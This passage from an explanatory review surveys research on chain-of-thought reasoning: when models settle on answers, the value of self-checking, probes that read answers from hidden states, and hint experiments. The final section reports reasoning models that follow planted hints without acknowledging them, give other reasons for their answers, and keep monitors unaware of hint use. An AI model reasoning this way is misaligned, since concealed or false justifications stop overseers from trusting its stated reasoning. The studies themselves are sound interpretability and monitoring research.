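Scalena and colleagues also set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no chain and its confidence with the full chain. In the example, the threshold is 0.64. The model has no real guess when its confidence is below the threshold, and once above it holds either its final answer or a provisional one, such as the 20 after the second sentence.

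Across 3,119 chains on mathematics problems from gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, the largest rise in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. So a single sentence usually accounts for most of the change. Where that sentence falls depends mainly on the model. Google's gemma-4-26B reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, depending on the set of problems, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. From then on, confidence stayed above the halfway threshold in every chain.

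These figures cover only chains that helped. The researchers kept a chain only if the model failed to answer the question correctly without reasoning and the chain raised the model's confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5, though not necessarily in one sentence. This filter removed the easiest questions, where the answer may be settled before the chain starts, so the share of text that comes after a settled answer may be larger in ordinary use.

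### The two sides of the boundary

Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often had a provisional answer that it later replaced. On one set of mathematics problems, these answers had an average probability of 0.69, and chains that contained one were more than twice as long as chains that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem mostly had the same provisional answers. These results are good evidence that the early part of the chain helps the model reach its final answer.

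The wording doesn't show where the boundary is. Sentences that open with "wait" or "but" were about as common after it as before it.

Scalena and colleagues also corrupted gpt-oss-20b's chains on hard mathematics problems by changing randomly chosen numbers by up to 5. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
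|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions also differed in how much text the model had. When the researchers corrupted the part before the boundary, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model saw only damaged text. When they corrupted the part after the boundary, the model still had the earlier part intact, which was enough to produce the answer. Later sentences often repeat earlier results, so keeping them might have preserved many answers in the first condition. A fairer test would corrupt the early numbers and leave the rest of the chain in place.

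Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal. But when half the numbers in those steps were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, even though the sound reasoning was still there. The model may sometimes have copied a corrupted statement of the answer, but even then the later text could affect the answer. The cuts show only that these steps rarely change an answer that is already settled, not that they have no effect. The researchers also warn against concluding that the later text is useless. It might, for example, help the model judge how confident to be, or help in later turns of a conversation.

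### A forced answer and a finished one

A forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to stop now. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance that this answer is right, which it calls the commitment, from the chance that the final answer will be right, which it calls the verdict. If *Y* is 1 when the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and 𝓕ₜ is everything written up to step *t*, the verdict is

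$$\Phi_t = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \mathcal{F}_t\,]$$

Suppose a model is adding up twenty numbers, which it can do reliably, and has reached the tenth. The commitment is close to zero, because the model doesn't have the total yet, but the verdict is close to one. The commitment should rise as the model goes on, but there is no reason to expect the verdict to rise or fall, because it already takes into account everything the model is likely to do next.

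In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut off Qwen3-32B's chains of thought after the first tenth. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it was right on 34% of mathematics problems. When they let it continue freely, at least six of eight continuations were right on 70% of the problems. For example, when asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, the model gave 50 as its forced answer, but all eight free continuations reached the correct answer, −50.

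A free continuation lets the model do the rest of the reasoning, so its success doesn't establish Wang and Zhu's conclusion that the model knows the answer before it can say it. Chains written from the question alone were right on 82% of the problems, so it isn't surprising that most continuations from a tenth of a chain succeed too. The result shows that the problems were within the model's ability, but not that its hidden states already contained −50. It also shows that forced answering can place the boundary much later than the point where the outcome is practically certain.

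### What checking is worth

In the example table, the last sentence checks the answer and adds only 0.02 to the confidence. If the fourth sentence had ended with 18, the same check could have exposed the mistake. The value of a check therefore depends on how often the first answer is wrong and how often the check catches the mistake.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for such corrections in the chains of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every possible answer stated in a chain, then compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the text between successive answers confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

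These gains look more substantial when compared with the number of errors. If first answers are right 80% of the time and checking adds 2.5 points, checking has removed an eighth of the errors. The method misses any checking that happens before the first answer appears. However, the models checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, so they don't use checking where it would help most.

Chains with a lot of checking are also useful as training data. Kang, Deng and colleagues cut correct chains at different points, from the first statement of the answer to the sixth, and trained two ordinary models on each version, with the same total amount of text. The models trained on the longest chains scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, with only 0.3 points from corrections. The researchers suggest that the extra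 text shows the model several ways to solve the same problem.

Similarly, *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that 85–95% of rechecks of intermediate steps only confirmed earlier work. The rest can still matter. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), when a check openly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps fed into a right final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the originals. This is only a correlation, since chains that contain such corrections may be better in other ways too.

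Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 6, near the start of a chain, let the model continue, and compared the chain's conclusion with the answer the model gave afterwards. The DeepSeek models in the table are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Models and problems | Error corrected in the chain | Chain ends wrong, but the answer is right |
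|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, grade-school mathematics | under 6% | 55–78% |
| Qwen3-4B, grade-school mathematics | 42.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 81.9% | 10.8% |

Qwen3-4B often corrected the error openly, so the later text clearly mattered for this model. The DeepSeek models usually carried the error through to a wrong conclusion but still gave the right answer. In one case, the chain concluded $20 and the model answered $18.

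Phan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden ability to detect errors. To test whether the model was instead solving the problem again after the chain ended, they hid the question at that point, and the pattern remained. They also found a direction in the hidden states that separated these repaired runs from ordinary ones. Pushing the hidden states along this direction made the models better at identifying mistakes, and pushing them the other way made the models worse.

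The models repaired few of their own errors. On unaltered grade-school problems, a wrong chain led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of all cases. That is roughly 5–11% of the chains that ended wrong, depending on the model. Planted errors may make checking look more effective than it is in practice, because they usually appear in problems the model can solve, while the model's own errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for it.

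Checking can also make answers worse. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the checks that the reasoning model QwQ wrote after answering corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of these checks repeated the earlier reasoning. A check that uses a different method, like the one in the table, is more likely to catch a mistake.

Checking an answer that is already right doesn't change it, but the same habit will sometimes correct a wrong answer. Calling all such checks epiphenomenal therefore makes sense only if each run is considered alone. To measure the value of checking, researchers would have to remove it from many runs, including those where the first answer was wrong, and count how many final answers got worse.

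### Performative reasoning on easy questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term "performative reasoning" for text that reads as if the model were still deciding when its hidden states already show strong confidence in an answer. The term doesn't require any intention to deceive. They studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each model's final answer at many points along the chain in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states, forced the model to give an answer, and had another language model, the monitor, read the text and report whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

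Boppana and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could predict the answer. On the science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. They summarise this as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise. A value near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the hidden states do.

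| Model | Recall questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Model size, like difficulty, affects how early the probe can read the answer. Among DeepSeek models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the probe could generally read the answer to a recall question earlier in larger models. Lanham and colleagues' tests also suggested that a larger model often has the answer already.

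Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of model mattered more than the difficulty of the problem. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer without a chain of thought, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text on those questions.

Some hesitation reflects real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 chains on recall questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end. These chains contained about 2 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per hundred steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. But these moments didn't reliably come just before or just after a change in the probe's reading, and the order differed between models and sets of questions.

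In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90% throughout. In another, the model was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. It first leaned towards the answer that is right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, the model considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

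The second example is a reason for caution about the label. If the model had stopped when the probe reached 90%, it would have missed the correction, so text written after that point can still matter. Stopping early does usually work, though. On recall questions, the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's chains once the probe reached 95%, which kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, stopping at 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half the tokens.

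### Answers readable before the first word

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer in the hidden states at the last token before the reasoning begins. They tested five small models (up to 9 billion parameters), none specially trained to reason, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. One asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone.

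Their probe is simple. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely a new question's hidden state points in the direction of *w*, the higher the probability the probe assigns to "yes". The standard measure of such a probe, AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so guessing scores 0.5. Cox and colleagues also took chains that had led to right answers and replaced them with either dots or a similar chain that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

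| Questions | AUC before any reasoning | Answers changed with dots | Answers changed with a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe worked least well on logical deduction, where writing a chain helped some models most. This fits the pattern Boppana and colleagues found. The models seem to have worked out more of the answer while writing the chain when the question required inference.

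The anachronism results show that a wrong chain can change an answer even when a probe can predict it. The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and removing the chain changed few answers, yet a wrong chain changed more than half of them. The model could apparently reach the answer without the text, but it often followed the text when the text contradicted that answer. Cox and colleagues describe the models as highly robust to both changes, which understates the effect of a wrong chain.

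They then tested whether the direction *w* affects the answer. While the model wrote its chain, they added a multiple of *w* to the hidden states at every new token:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes", and a negative α pushes it towards "no". This reversed more than half of the answers and worked better than an equally strong push in a random direction. Sometimes the model then invented facts that supported the new answer, and sometimes it stated the facts correctly but drew the opposite conclusion. In one chain, for example, the model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called this implausible.

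Cox and colleagues argue that cases like the limes show that the answer was decided outside the text. But the push was applied throughout the chain and the answer, so it doesn't isolate a decision made before the first word. It also damaged the reasoning more generally. In a random sample of 200 reversed answers, 108 chains had both false facts and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 had false facts that supported the conclusion, and only 40 were like the limes.

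The probe may also detect something other than a decision. A hidden state that encodes a clash between Iwo Jima and an iPhone will predict a "yes" even if the model hasn't yet reached that answer. Cox and colleagues accept a version of this. They think the probe detects general concepts, such as implausibility, that are enough to determine the answer in context.

Researchers can also read information in the hidden states without being able to use it to control the answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes to read the carried digits when a 7-billion-parameter model adds numbers, and the probes worked well. But when Dalton used activation patching to replace the hidden states with those from a sum with the opposite carry, none of the 64 attempts changed the answer as the new carry implied. The patches may have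 missed the right places, so this doesn't show that the model ignores the carries.

The results for small models may not extend to reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated their test on gpt-oss-20b, the probe did well only on the anachronisms task, and steering the model along the probe's direction had almost no effect on its answers, even for that task. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written chain. However, they tested only one reasoning model, and another steering method might have changed its answers.

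Settling on an answer early saves effort when the answer is right, but reasoning often fails to correct a wrong one. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked an open model 210 times whether to walk or drive in a situation where driving was correct. The model chose walking in 95% of the attempts that gave an answer, and turning on its thinking mode corrected only about 5% more. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, trusted sources with impossible statistics about as much as sources with valid ones, whether or not they reasoned first. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studied a small model that answers questions about images. In about a third of its errors, the model had settled on the wrong option by the middle of its chain.

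### Reasons for an answer the model was given

If a model settles on an answer early, its chain of thought may justify that answer instead of reporting how the model reached it. Researchers usually test for this by putting a hint in the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues made A the right option in every worked example. Models then chose A more often on new questions and gave other reasons for choosing it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says such results suggest that chains often give false reasons for a model's answer.

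Reasoning models did better but still usually failed to mention the hints they had used. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Newer measurements vary widely. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models followed a misleading hint. The models failed to acknowledge the hint in either the chain or the answer in only 11.8% of these cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the models were different and a model can mention a hint in its chain without admitting that the hint decided its answer.

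A model can also mention a hint in its chain of thought but leave it out of its answer. In more than half of Young's cases, the answer text did not mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. That count is approximate because it comes from a keyword search. Someone who sees only the answer could easily conclude that the model never noticed the hint.

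Training can make a model rely on hints without making it mention them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. The model followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned the hints in its chains. When the researchers changed the training so that the answer depended more on the chain, the model mentioned hints more often and followed fewer wrong ones.

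Because of results like these, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation of a model's answer. They still see uses for it in communication and monitoring, but want researchers to verify it by other means first. In a reply to an earlier version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test checks the chain for one particular fact and ignores the rest.

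Researchers took chains that had failed the hint test, meaning they never mentioned the hint, and replaced them with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many combinations of model and task, and 60% in one, so those answers had depended on the chains. How much of the hint's effect went through the chain varied with the kind of hint. Most of the effect bypassed the chain when metadata in the prompt stated the answer, but most of it went through the chain when black squares marked the right option in the examples.

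Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that such chains are not purely after-the-fact justification. That follows if "after the fact" means that the text has no effect. But if a hint makes a model favour option B and the model then writes a one-sided argument for B, that argument will make B still more likely. The chain will then carry part of the hint's effect, even though the model favoured B before it wrote any reasons.

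The effect can also run the other way. With hints in metadata, Qwen3-32B wrote chains that made the hinted option less likely.

A model has more trouble hiding its use of a hint when it needs the chain to work out what the hint means. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared simple hints with complex ones in eleven models. All eleven sometimes followed simple hints and concealed it, though the highest rate was about ten times the lowest. The researchers also found that earlier tests of complex hints were flawed because they included questions the model couldn't answer on its own. Keeping only questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could already answer roughly halved how often it followed complex hints, but hardly changed how often it followed simple ones.
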